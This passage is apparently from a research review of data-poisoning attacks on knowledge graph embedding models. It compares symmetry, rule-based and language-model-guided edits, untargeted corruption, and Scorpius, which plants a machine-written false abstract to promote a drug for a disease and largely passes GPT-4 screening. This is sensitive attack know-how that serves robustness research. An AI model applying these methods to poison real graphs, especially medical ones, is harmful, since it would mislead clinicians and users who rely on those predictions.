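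On FB15k-237, random additions account for much of the damage. They lowered DistMult's MRR by 0.07, compared with 0.15 for the best symmetry attack. For ComplEx, the drops were 0.07 and 0.10. Because these gaps are small, choosing the best of three methods somewhat overstates the attack's advantage. As with deletions, the graph's density probably protects the targets, and Bhardwaj and colleagues expect that an attacker would need more additions per target.

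In the thesis, Bhardwaj also compares these attacks with instance-attribution attacks, allowing each attack two additions per target. On ComplEx and WN18RR, the best instance-attribution attack left an MRR of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for symmetry. On FB15k-237, the scores were closer, at 0.54 and 0.51. The symmetry attack also chose its additions faster, taking about 10 seconds for DistMult on FB15k-237, while the gradient methods took at least 30 minutes.

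Bhardwaj offers two explanations for the gap. ComplEx may be sensitive to symmetry, or the decoy attack may suit the evaluation better because it aims at the target's rank, while the attribution methods aim at its score. The second explanation is consistent with the results, in which many targets seem to have dropped one place in the ranking. It also suggests that an attack on both score and rank would do more damage than an attack on either alone.

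### Where inversion and composition failed

WN18RR and FB15k-237 lack inverse relations, so an inversion attack has little to exploit in them. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this explanation on WN18, which still has inverse relations. There, inversion did more damage to ComplEx than any other attack, lowering its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84 and its Hits@1 from 0.99 to 0.68.

The missing relations don't explain why inversion was hardly better than random additions on DistMult, even with WN18. The cause may be how the attack searches for an inverse relation. It looks for a vector whose entries multiply with those of the target relation to give 1, so for a relation at (3, 1) it looks for (1/3, 1). But DistMult ignores direction, so it can represent "hypernym" and its inverse "hyponym" with nearly the same vector, and the true inverse of the relation at (3, 1) may well lie near (3, 1) too.

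On WN18RR, the composition attack made the targets easier for TransE to predict instead of harder, raising its MRR from 0.36 to between 0.53 and 0.57. The decoys' ranks also improved. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that TransE is so sensitive to composition that adding the pattern helps it with all triples, and that the effect is strongest on WN18RR because the original graph has no composition patterns.

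Other researchers disagree about that last point. *RotatE* (2019) names composition as one of the main patterns in WN18RR. *Convolutional Complex Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) lists composite relations for the Freebase samples but not for the WordNet ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they know of no formal measurement of the patterns in these benchmarks.

The symmetry attack with soft truth also counts against their explanation. It adds no composition, yet it raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR just as much, to 0.57, and Hits@1 from 0.03 to 0.36.

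The very low starting value may explain this result. Yao and Xu (2019), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation*, show that TransE can fit a symmetric relation perfectly only if the relation's vector is zero, since h + r = t and t + r = h give r = 0. The entity nearest to h + r is then h itself. They trained TransE on a version of WN18 with every missing reverse triple added for symmetric relations, and tested it on 10,000 nonsense triples that link an entity to itself through a symmetric relation. The model ranked all of them first.

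The correct answer can therefore rank second at best for such a relation. This is consistent with *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020), in which TransE ranked the correct answer first for only 2.8% of queries on WN18RR but in the top ten for 49.5%.

Additions that push the relation vector away from zero would stop the query's own entity from ranking first and improve the ranks of the correct answers. Soft truth favours such additions because it picks decoys that look false but whose mirror images look true. Training on those mirror images teaches the model that the relation has a direction. This would explain the symmetry result, but it is less clear that it explains the composition result, because those additions use other relations. Neither account has been tested directly.

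### Sensitive models or a symmetric graph

Bhardwaj and colleagues take the success of the symmetry attacks as a sign that all four models are sensitive to symmetry. Another possible explanation is that WN18RR has many symmetric relations, so any model that fits it well has to rely on reversed triples.

Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that three of WN18RR's 11 relations are symmetric and cover 30,933 of the 86,835 training triples, or 36%. For 1,052 test triples (34%), the training set contains the same triple with its two entities swapped. The share of such triples among the attack's targets is probably much higher, because the attack study kept only test triples that the model ranked well, and most models predict symmetric relations in WN18RR easily. If DistMult ranked all 1,052 in the top ten, they would make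 up 80% of its 1,315 targets.

For such a target, the symmetry attack copies the kind of evidence the model already uses. The model predicts (Karl, affiliated with, Joe) because the graph contains (Joe, affiliated with, Karl), and the attacker adds (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) to support the false answer Bob. Joe and Bob should then have similar scores, which is consistent with the many targets that seem to have dropped to second place.

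Results on FB15k-237 partly test the rival explanation. Yao and Xu count 12% of its training triples as symmetric, compared with 34% in WN18RR. According to Rossi and colleagues' 2020 comparison, the dataset was also built so that no test triple has its mirror image in the training set. Symmetry attacks were much weaker there, as the rival explanation predicts, but they still did at least as much damage as every other attack on all four models. The weaker effect could equally come from the graph's density.

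The two explanations are easier to tell apart on WN18. Its three clearly symmetric relations cover about 22% of the training triples, by Yao and Xu's counts. The best symmetry attack lowered ComplEx's Hits@1 by 20 percentage points, from 0.99 to 0.79, roughly the drop expected if the attack worked only on targets with symmetric relations. DistMult's Hits@1 fell by 50 points, from 0.67 to 0.17, and ConvE's by 36, which is too much to come from symmetric relations alone. DistMult's weakness is therefore built into its scoring function, while ComplEx seems to be vulnerable mainly where it has learned from the graph that a relation is symmetric.

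Some cases don't fit this division. "Hypernym" has a clear direction, yet Bhardwaj found that some of the ComplEx targets that fell furthest on WN18RR used this relation, including the "date" and "month" example. Neither the paper nor the thesis breaks down the results by relation, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

Independent evidence is also scarce. *LLMAtKGE* leaves the decoy attack out of its comparison. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) groups it with attacks that depend on detailed knowledge of the model. This is only partly true for symmetry, because the attacker uses the model to choose a decoy but needs only the names of two entities and a relation to write the reversed triple. An attacker without access to the model could pick the decoy at random, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test this.

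## Attacks that use learned rules or language models

An attacker who can read the training graph but has no access to the embedding model can still look for the facts that make a target triple predictable. Betz and colleagues' attack learns logical rules from the graph, finds the most reliable rule that leads to the target, and deletes or alters a triple that the rule depends on. Although it uses none of the model's embeddings, scores or gradients, it did about as much damage as the best white-box attacks.

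### From a rule to an edit

The rules come from AnyBURL, a program that searches a graph for recurring patterns. Betz and colleagues restricted it to three forms:

- (x, r₁, y) ⇒ (x, r, y)
- (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y)
- (x, r₁, a) ⇒ (x, r, b), where a and b are particular entities.

The two entities in a triple may also swap places, so the first form covers the decoy attack's symmetry and inversion patterns, and the second covers composition. Betz and colleagues left out longer chains because earlier work suggested that embedding models may not represent them well.

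A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are correct. If a rule predicts 100 triples and the graph contains 76 of them, its confidence is 0.76.

For a given target, the attack collects every rule that predicts it from training triples and keeps the one with the highest confidence. The one or two training triples that satisfy this rule's conditions are the explanation of the target. Inferring facts that would explain an observation is called abduction. The attacker deletes one triple from the explanation, chosen at random if there are two. The search applies only one rule at a time, so it can miss a better explanation that chains several rules.

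One of the targets in FB15k-237 is (Sawashiro, nationality, Japan), about the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro. The most confident rule that predicts it, with a confidence of 0.76, is that people born in a place have the nationality of the country where that place is located. The explanation consists of two training triples, (Sawashiro, born in, Tokyo) and (Tokyo, located in, Japan), and the attacker deletes one of them. The choice may matter, because removing the birthplace affects only Sawashiro, while removing Tokyo's location removes a triple that the rule uses for everyone born there. But Tokyo probably appears in so many triples that losing one would barely move its embedding.

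To add a triple, the attacker copies the chosen triple, keeps the entity it shares with the target, and replaces the other with a random entity that never appears in that role in the graph. This might produce (Sawashiro, born in, Carbohydrate). Betz and colleagues call such triples senseless statements, and a check on entity types would catch most of them. The original triple stays in the graph, as it does with the additions in the instance-attribution paper.

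AnyBURL learned the rules once per graph, which took 100 seconds. Choosing both edits for a target then took about 0.05 seconds, which was slightly slower than comparing triple vectors and faster than comparing gradients.

### Results beside the white-box attacks

Betz and colleagues tested the attack on DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE in their corrected re-run of the instance-attribution experiment. The table gives the targets' MRR, which was 1 before the attacks. The white-box column shows the most damaging of seven attacks, which were Zhang and colleagues' method and six similarity measures from the instance-attribution paper.

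| Benchmark | Edit | Model | Retrained, no edits | Random, in the neighbourhood | Best white-box | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR | deletion | DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR | deletion | ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| WN18RR | deletion | ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| WN18RR | addition | DistMult | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
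| WN18RR | addition | ComplEx | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| WN18RR | addition | ConvE | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.878 |
| FB15k-237 | deletion | DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| FB15k-237 | deletion | ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| FB15k-237 | deletion | ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| FB15k-237 | addition | DistMult | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| FB15k-237 | addition | ComplEx | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
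| FB15k-237 | addition | ConvE | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.799 |

On WN18RR, the rule-based deletions came within 0.01 of the best white-box result for every model, and the rule-based additions did more damage than any white-box attack. If anything, the comparison favours the white-box attacks, because their column shows the best of seven methods, chosen after the results were known. No white-box method was best throughout, whereas the rule-based attack worked on all three models with the same edits.

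The results on FB15k-237 are much less informative. Rule-based deletions lowered MRR by only 0.04 to 0.05 more than retraining on the unedited graph did, and the white-box attacks were no more effective. Rule-based additions hurt ConvE less than random additions did.

Keeping such a model secret offers little protection if its graph is public. The attacker still needs the graph, and a bank's fraud-detection graph would be much harder to obtain than Wikidata.

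### Do embedding models follow the rules?

Betz and colleagues conclude that symbolic rules can partly explain an embedding model's predictions after the fact. AnyBURL's rules were learned without access to any of the models, yet removing the triples they picked out severely degraded the predictions of all three. This is good evidence that the models depend on those triples, but weaker evidence that they have learned anything like the rules.

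A single rule probably accounts for most of the attack's success on WN18RR. To explain (breakable, derivationally related form, break), AnyBURL used the mirrored triple and a symmetry rule with a confidence of 0.92. Betz and colleagues report that this rule explains many of the targets, because the experiment accepts only triples that the model ranks first in both directions. An attacker could find these deletions without learning any rules, by swapping the target's head and tail and checking whether the resulting triple is in the graph. The study did not include this simpler attack, so it is unclear how much the other rules contributed.

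The rule and the model can also make the same prediction for different reasons. AnyBURL gives the symmetry rule a high confidence because the graph contains many mirrored pairs. DistMult would treat the relation as symmetric even if the graph contained none. A rule learner finds patterns in the graph, so it would miss weaknesses that come from the scoring function alone.

FB15k-237 has more varied rules. One predicts, with a confidence of 0.86, that cheese contains any nutrient that milk contains, and Betz and colleagues use it to explain why a model predicts carbohydrate for cheese. But such explanations are hard to test with a single deletion, because when several facts support a prediction, deleting one should change little whether or not the model follows the rule. For example, the graph also records that Sawashiro is a Japanese voice actor and that she lives in Tokyo, and other rules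 derive her nationality from each of these facts. Betz and colleagues found these rules by repeating the attack on her triple, each time leaving out the facts they had already deleted. A fairer test would delete all the supporting facts together and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of facts at random, but Betz and colleagues report no such result.

### Choosing edits with language models

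The rules don't use the meaning of the entities' names. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, used this information through a language model already trained on large amounts of text. *LLMAtKGE* calls this method PLM-Attack and reports that it encodes the meaning of each triple as a vector, adds information about the graph's structure from random walks, and uses similarity to find the triples that matter most to the target. This resembles instance similarity, except that the vectors come from text and graph structure instead of the model under attack.

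*LLMAtKGE*, published in October 2025, uses a language model to choose the edit and explain the choice. The method first shortens the list of candidate triples, because a well-connected entity has too many to fit into one request and a long list makes the model's choices less consistent.

For a deletion, the candidates are the triples in the target's neighbourhood. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, turns the text of each triple into a vector, and the filter keeps the triples closest to the target. The researchers tried keeping 3 to 10 triples on WN18RR and 5 to 30 on FB15k-237. To help the filter use more than wording, they also trained it to tell true triples from false ones and gave it a summary of each entity's wider surroundings in the graph. This summary starts from TransE embeddings, which an attacker with the graph could train independently. The extra training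 took about three hours on WN18RR and eight on FB15k-237.

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, then receives the short list as a multiple-choice question and picks the triple to delete. For an addition, the attacker replaces one entity in an influential triple with a nearby one, two or three links away from the target's entities. The filter prioritizes the candidates that are most central to the graph by three standard measures, and Qwen3-8B again makes the final choice.

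The table shows the targets' MRR after one deletion per target. The targets are test triples that all four models ranked first. This requirement may leave a small and unusual sample on WN18RR, where TransE ranks very few test triples first.

| Benchmark | Model | Random | Influence function | Rules | PLM-Attack | *LLMAtKGE* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
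| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

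On WN18RR, *LLMAtKGE* did the most damage to all three multiplicative models. The rule attack and PLM-Attack performed about equally, probably because both delete the mirrored triple for most targets. It is less clear why *LLMAtKGE* outperformed them by 0.06 to 0.10, since it should also mostly choose mirrored triples.

Some of the advantage comes from how the study reports its results. It tested several prompts for Qwen3, with and without a worked example and entity descriptions. The WN18RR deletion results in the main comparison match the best prompt for each model, which an attacker who can't see the model couldn't identify. For the multiplicative models, the choice between the two best prompts changes MRR by only 0.01 or 0.02. But the prompt that worked best on the other three models left TransE at an MRR of 0.73, the same as random deletion.

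The comparison with white-box attacks is also weaker than it looks for ConvE. In the 2021 instance-attribution study, influence functions lowered ConvE's MRR on WN18RR to 0.22, but in the *LLMAtKGE* re-run they did no better than random deletion, so something may have gone wrong in the re-run. *LLMAtKGE* also leaves out the gradient-similarity attacks, which lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.17 in 2021. Its own result of 0.14 is at most a small improvement on that, and the two studies used different targets.

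On FB15k-237, *LLMAtKGE* was barely better than random deletion against DistMult, and PLM-Attack did more damage to both DistMult and ComplEx. Shortening the candidate list to five triples weakened the attack further. MRR was then 0.70 for both models, higher than after random deletions, so the filter may have been discarding the useful triples. Random deletions left the multiplicative models at 0.62 to 0.68, close to the 2021 results and far below the 0.82 to 0.87 that Betz and colleagues measured after correcting the ranks. *LLMAtKGE* therefore seems to have computed ranks the original way, which exaggerates every drop on this graph.

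Additions again did far less damage than deletions. On WN18RR, the additions chosen by *LLMAtKGE* left DistMult at 0.92 and ComplEx at 0.91, while the older rule attack lowered them to 0.86 and 0.82. On FB15k-237, only TransE did clearly worse than under random additions, with an MRR of 0.65 against 0.74. The paper suggests that on WN18RR the mirrored triples support the targets too strongly for one false triple to offset.

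### What the explanations are worth

*LLMAtKGE* presents its written explanations as its main advantage over earlier attacks. For the target (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), Qwen3 chose the mirrored triple from five candidates. Its explanation was that the two triples reinforce each other and that the embedding model would be less confident with only one of them. This agrees with what the white-box studies found.

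The same explanation also contains a mistake. Qwen3 correctly took (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia) to mean that hyperpyrexia is a kind of pyrexia, but it read (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) in the opposite direction and suggested that this true triple might be wrong. The error didn't affect its choice, which shows that an attack can succeed even when some of the reasoning behind it is wrong.

Qwen3 never sees the embedding model, so its explanation of how that model reached a prediction is a guess based on the graph and general knowledge. Retraining tests whether the chosen triple matters, but not whether it matters for the reason Qwen3 gives. The paper presents case studies but doesn't test the explanations. The rules that Betz and colleagues use as explanations have the same limit, but anyone can check how often a rule holds in the graph.

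The worked example makes the explanations even less informative, because Qwen3 may only be following it when it repeats the same argument for another target. The example has a target about the verbs "telephone" and "call", with the explanation that deleting the mirrored triple is the best attack because ConvE and similar models rely heavily on symmetric evidence. Its answer field gives the number of a different option, apparently by mistake. Qwen3 can still find good deletions without the example. With neither the example nor the entity descriptions, the attack lowered DistMult to 0.24 and ConvE to 0.17.

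In another case, apparently from a simpler version of the attack, the target triple linked "throbbing" to "throb". The options included the mirrored triple and one that looked identical to the target. Qwen3 switched between these two without settling on an answer, and ended by writing that it was confused. The identical-looking triple was probably about another sense of "throb". A method that reads names instead of entity identifiers can't tell such triples apart unless it also receives the definitions.

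### Planting false facts

Most of the attacks so far try to make a model miss a true fact. An attacker may instead want it to predict a false one, and may have other kinds of access. Banerjee and colleagues' *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* (2021) uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). According to Memariani, Sharma and colleagues' *When Confidence Turns Against You* (2026), its agent picks triples based on how the target's score changes. *MaSS* (2023) adds paths of plausible-looking triples to make a model predict a chosen false fact while leaving its other predictions largely intact. It reports that this works on six models without access to their internals.

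All of these methods assume that the attacker can change triples directly. Biomedical graphs often get their triples from software that extracts them from research papers, so an attacker would have to influence them through the text. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can use a single false abstract to make a drug rank higher as a treatment for a particular disease.

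The researchers built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from 3,818,528 paper abstracts in Medline, a database of biomedical literature. They used DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx as link predictors, which ranked all the drugs as answers to a query about the disease. For the main test, they paired each of the 80 drugs that Medline mentions most often with five random diseases, which gave 400 targets. They added each false abstract to the collection separately, then rebuilt the graph and retrained the model. This kept the edit for one target from affecting the result for another, which can happen when a study pools its edits.

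Before testing any text, Yang and colleagues added one false link between the drug and the disease directly to the graph. The share of promoted drugs ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. Promoting a drug this way is much easier than pushing down a true fact, because training on a link between two entities directly raises that pair's score. Perhaps more surprisingly, about a third of the drugs still missed the top ten. ConvE reacted less than the other two models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its network, whose parameters are shared across the whole graph, so one new link changes them little. Sharing parameters didn't protect ConvE from deletions on WN18RR.

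In a separate test, Yang and colleagues examined the software that turns text into triples. They chose 2,000 random pairs of a drug and a disease with no link in the graph, and altered real abstracts to mention each pair. Each of four extraction programs, one specialised in biomedicine, recorded the false relation for at least 30% of the pairs.

The full system, Scorpius, selects a false link to plant, and a language model then writes an abstract from which the extraction software should recover that link. Scorpius weighs each possible link's estimated effect, calculated with influence functions, against how plausible the link looks. The link need not join the drug directly to the disease, since such a claim would be easy to notice. Choosing the link requires trained embeddings, so the attacker needs either white-box access or a good substitute model. Because the literature is public, training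 a substitute is more realistic here than for a private graph.

By adding one abstract to 3.8 million, Scorpius moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. This was almost as effective as inserting the chosen link directly into the graph, which suggests that turning the link into text weakens the attack only slightly. Scorpius was less successful at promoting drugs for all diseases at once. That experiment ranked drugs by PageRank, a measure of how central an entity is to the network, so it provides no evidence about embedding models.

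Rare and newly introduced drugs were easier to promote than common ones, so the main experiment, which used the 80 most-mentioned drugs, probably understates the risk for obscure ones. Larger graphs with more entity types were harder to poison, but the attack still worked on a graph of 120,000 entities when defences were weak.

A graph built from bioRxiv, a server for papers not yet peer reviewed, was more vulnerable than one built from Medline. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. But they inserted the false abstract into both collections automatically, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers would have stopped it. They also matched the two graphs by number of entities but not by number of links, so a difference in density could explain the result.

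The default defence removes implausible-looking links before the model uses the graph. At low and medium strictness, promoted drugs still rose substantially in the rankings. At high strictness they rose much less, but the filter also discarded many real links and made the model's predictions worse. A second defence used GPT-4 to judge the abstracts, and 78.2% of the false ones passed even its strict version. Human evaluators also had trouble telling the false abstracts from ones written by people.

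## Lowering a model's accuracy across the whole graph

An attacker may want to make a knowledge graph unreliable in general rather than target a particular fact. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, compare this to a denial-of-service attack, for example on the chatbots of government websites. The attacker usually can't know which facts people will ask about, so the edits have to damage predictions across the whole graph. Four studies since 2024 measure this damage, mainly by the fall in MRR over a benchmark's whole test set. They choose the triples to change at random, by logical rules, by a model's scores, or by how clearly each triple outscores its competitors.

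### Budgets of thousands of triples

In their targeted experiments, Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted one triple for each of 100 targets, which is 0.04% of the training triples in FB15k-237 or 0.12% of those in WN18RR. The untargeted studies mostly change between 2% and 10% of the training triples. Ten percent is 27,212 triples in FB15k-237 and 8,684 in WN18RR. A single false edit to a public graph could easily escape notice, but making thousands would probably require automated accounts or control of a data source.

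The gap is smaller when measured per fact. A 10% budget allows about 1.3 edits per test triple on FB15k-237, which has 20,466 test triples, and 2.8 on WN18RR, which has 3,134. The untargeted attacker does not know which facts to target. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did when they attacked all the test facts of WN18. Their additions, at most 3.5% of the training set, lowered DistMult's Hits@1 by 15 percentage points, while random additions lowered it by 2.

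### Random changes to the graph, the labels and the parameters

Kapoor and colleagues choose at random what to change, so their results show how much damage an attacker could do without a strategy for choosing changes. They published the work again in 2025 as *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks*, which describes the experiments better than the earlier term "non-adversarial".

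They tested DistMult, ComplEx and three newer models. QMult extends DistMult to quaternions, numbers with four parts. Keci uses a more general algebra that includes DistMult and ComplEx as special cases. MuRE rescales the head's embedding, adds a relation vector and measures the distance to the tail, so it is closer to TransE. The graphs were FB15k-237, WN18RR, UMLS (135 medical concepts), KINSHIP (family ties among 104 people) and NELL-995-h100 (22,411 entities, with facts that software extracted).

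All five models trained by Dettmers and colleagues' method, in which an example is a pair (h, r) with a label for every entity: 1 for the tails in the graph and 0 for all others. This gives three places to interfere:

- Graph: replace the head or the relation of an example. The pair (Einstein, born in), labelled with Ulm, becomes (Laplace, born in) or (Einstein, capital of) and keeps the same labels.
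- Labels: keep the pair and flip every label, so that Einstein was born everywhere except Ulm.
- Parameters: add random noise to the embedding of the head or the relation before each pass through the training data.

Only the first resembles poisoning a public graph, because an attacker would need access to the training process to flip labels or add noise to embeddings.

Changes to the graph did the least harm. On four of the five graphs, nearly all the models performed clearly worse only when Kapoor and colleagues altered 32% or 64% of the examples. On FB15k-237, MuRE and Keci already declined when 8% were altered. QMult's results on WN18RR and NELL-995-h100 varied a lot between runs with different random seeds. Altering a small share of the examples improved DistMult on UMLS and, on NELL-995-h100, every model except MuRE. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that these changes kept the models from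 overfitting, that is, from memorising details of the training data that don't carry over to new facts.

Flipping labels at a rate of 0.1% reduced the MRR of all five models to nearly zero on the three larger graphs. This is weak evidence about the models themselves, because each flip changes so much of the training data. WN18RR has 40,943 entities, so flipping the labels of a pair with one known tail adds 40,942 false facts to a graph of 86,835 triples, making almost a third of the training facts false. On UMLS and KINSHIP, a flip adds only about a hundred false facts, and MRR fell more gradually.

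Noise in the embeddings lowered the models' accuracy on every graph once the noise rate reached 16%. On the two small graphs, accuracy began to fall at 1% or 2%, and noise did more damage than flipped labels. QMult's results again varied between runs on WN18RR.

These results probably understate the effect of randomly poisoning a graph. As Kapoor and colleagues describe the graph changes, the attack picks new examples in each batch, so at a rate of 8% the model would still see the correct version of a typical example in about 92% of passes. In a poisoned graph, the same triples stay wrong throughout training. Memariani and colleagues tested this case as a baseline in *When Confidence Turns Against You*. They replaced the head, relation or tail of randomly chosen triples once, before training. The table gives the percentage fall in MRR after they corrupted 6% of the triples, averaged over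 six runs.

| Graph | DistMult | ComplEx | QMult | MuRE | Keci |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KINSHIP | 8.4 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| UMLS | 14.7 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| FB15k-237 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| WN18RR | 12.2 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 13.5 | 7.9 |

Accuracy on NELL-995-h100, which hardly changed in the first study, fell by 3% to 10% here. No model was consistently the most robust. Keci lost the most accuracy of any model on KINSHIP and FB15k-237 and the least on UMLS and WN18RR.

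### Editing the triples that support logical rules

The rule-based targeted attack deletes a triple that a rule uses to predict the target. Without a target, an attacker can try to weaken the rules themselves. Zhao, Chen and colleagues do this in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. Their attacker can read the training graph but has no access to the model or the test triples.

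Take the rule

(x, born in, z) and (z, located in, y) ⇒ (x, nationality, y).

Suppose five people in the graph have a birthplace whose country is also in the graph, and the graph lists the predicted nationality for three of them. Of the other two, one has a different nationality listed and one has none. Under the usual definitions, which *Rule2Text* (2025) sets out, the rule's support is 3 and its confidence is 3/5 = 0.6. A more lenient measure, which *ChatRule* (2023) calls PCA confidence, leaves out the person with no listed nationality, because the graph can't show that the prediction is wrong. This gives 3/4 = 0.75.

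An attacker can lower the standard confidence in two ways. Deleting one of the three confirmed nationalities turns a success into a failure and lowers the confidence to 2/5 = 0.4. Deleting that person's birthplace instead removes the case and lowers the confidence to 2/4 = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues use the first method, deleting triples that confirm a rule's conclusion. For each relation, they take the 50 most confident rules and find the training triples that these rules correctly predict. A triple's influence is the mean or maximum confidence of the rules that predict it, and the attack deletes the most influential triples until it has used up the budget.

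The attack's confidence values come from NCRL, a neural rule learner described in *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), and are not counts. NCRL scores a rule by the probability that the rule's conclusion can replace its conditions, according to learned representations of the relations. A rule could therefore get a high value even if few triples in the graph confirm it.

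For additions, the attack takes the ten rules with the lowest confidence for each relation and makes them worse by replacing one relation in each rule's conditions with the one that most often occurs at the same entities. If 100 entities have a "born in" triple and 40 of them also have a "studied in" triple, the correlation is 0.4. Swapping the two could produce the rule that people were born in the country where they studied. The attack then applies the altered rules to the graph and adds a sample of the false triples they predict, such as one giving James Cameron's country of birth as the United States. Using a correlated relation keeps the rule applicable, since a rule that required a place to have a job would match nothing. It also makes many of the false triples look more natural than random ones, so a check on entity types would probably miss more of them.

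The choice of relation greatly affects the results for DistMult on WN18RR. Rule-based additions with a randomly chosen replacement relation left its MRR at 0.399, about the same as on the clean graph, while the correlation-based additions lowered it to 0.244.

The next table gives the MRR on all test triples with a budget of 10%. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which compute an entity's embedding partly from its neighbours' embeddings. RNNLogic and NCRL predict facts with learned rules.

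| Benchmark | Model | No edits | Random deletion | Rule deletion | Random addition | Rule addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.276 | 0.259 |
| FB15k-237 | R-GCN | 0.277 | 0.247 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.254 |
| FB15k-237 | CompGCN | 0.352 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.346 | 0.348 |
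| FB15k-237 | RNNLogic | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.324 |
| FB15k-237 | NCRL | 0.407 | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.362 | 0.344 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.154 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.387 | 0.440 | 0.333 |
| WN18RR | R-GCN | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.304 | 0.359 | 0.376 |
| WN18RR | CompGCN | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.444 | 0.458 |
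| WN18RR | RNNLogic | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.329 | 0.441 | 0.394 |
| WN18RR | NCRL | 0.235 | 0.267 | 0.240 | 0.214 | 0.186 |

Deleting a random tenth of the graph did most of the damage that rule-based deletions of the same size did to TransE, DistMult and ComplEx. On FB15k-237, rule-based deletions lowered the models' MRR by at most 0.004 more than random ones did. Rule-based deletion looks somewhat stronger when measured by Hits@10. On WN18RR, it lowered DistMult's Hits@10 from 53% to 45%, while random deletion lowered it to 48%.

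Additions worked differently on WN18RR, where DistMult lost 38% of its MRR but only 10% of its Hits@10. Many correct answers must therefore have dropped a few places while staying in the top ten. A few false competitors per query would have this effect, as in the symmetry attack. On FB15k-237, TransE was the most vulnerable of the three models to additions, but random additions lowered its MRR just as much. Zhao and colleagues found that TransE normally gives similar embeddings to relations of the same type, such as those about films, and that these embeddings were much less similar after the rule-based additions.

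Rule-based additions affected the graph neural networks least and didn't lower R-GCN's MRR on WN18RR at all. But R-GCN deteriorated sharply as the number of deletions grew, probably because it relies so heavily on information from an entity's neighbours.

Rule-based deletions hurt RNNLogic most, as expected for a model that works with rules, and lowered its MRR on WN18RR by 29%. NCRL's results were erratic. Random deletions raised its MRR on both graphs, and on WN18RR even the chosen deletions left it slightly above its starting value. Zhao and colleagues conclude that rule-based models resisted deletions on WN18RR better than the other two families. They averaged the two models' Hits@10, but RNNLogic's fell by 31% and NCRL's did not fall, so the average does not represent either model. NCRL also differs from the other victims because it supplied the rules for the attack.

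Zhao and colleagues also adapted two of the 2021 instance-attribution attacks, using random training triples in place of the unknown targets and TransE in place of the attacked model. On WN18RR, the adapted deletions lowered the accuracy of DistMult and ComplEx less than random deletions did. The original attacks were very effective against the same models when given the targets, so the weak results are mostly due to the missing information.

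In a further test, on triples that TransE ranked in the top ten, the composition attack lowered MRR from 0.42 to 0.40, while the same number of rule-based additions lowered it to 0.37. In its original study, the composition attack had instead raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR, from 0.36 to at least 0.53. The later paper doesn't discuss this contradiction. One possible reason is the stand-in targets.

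### Choosing triples by their scores

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues consider an attacker who can submit triples to a prediction service and see their scores. They ask whether a training triple's score indicates how much damage corrupting it would do.

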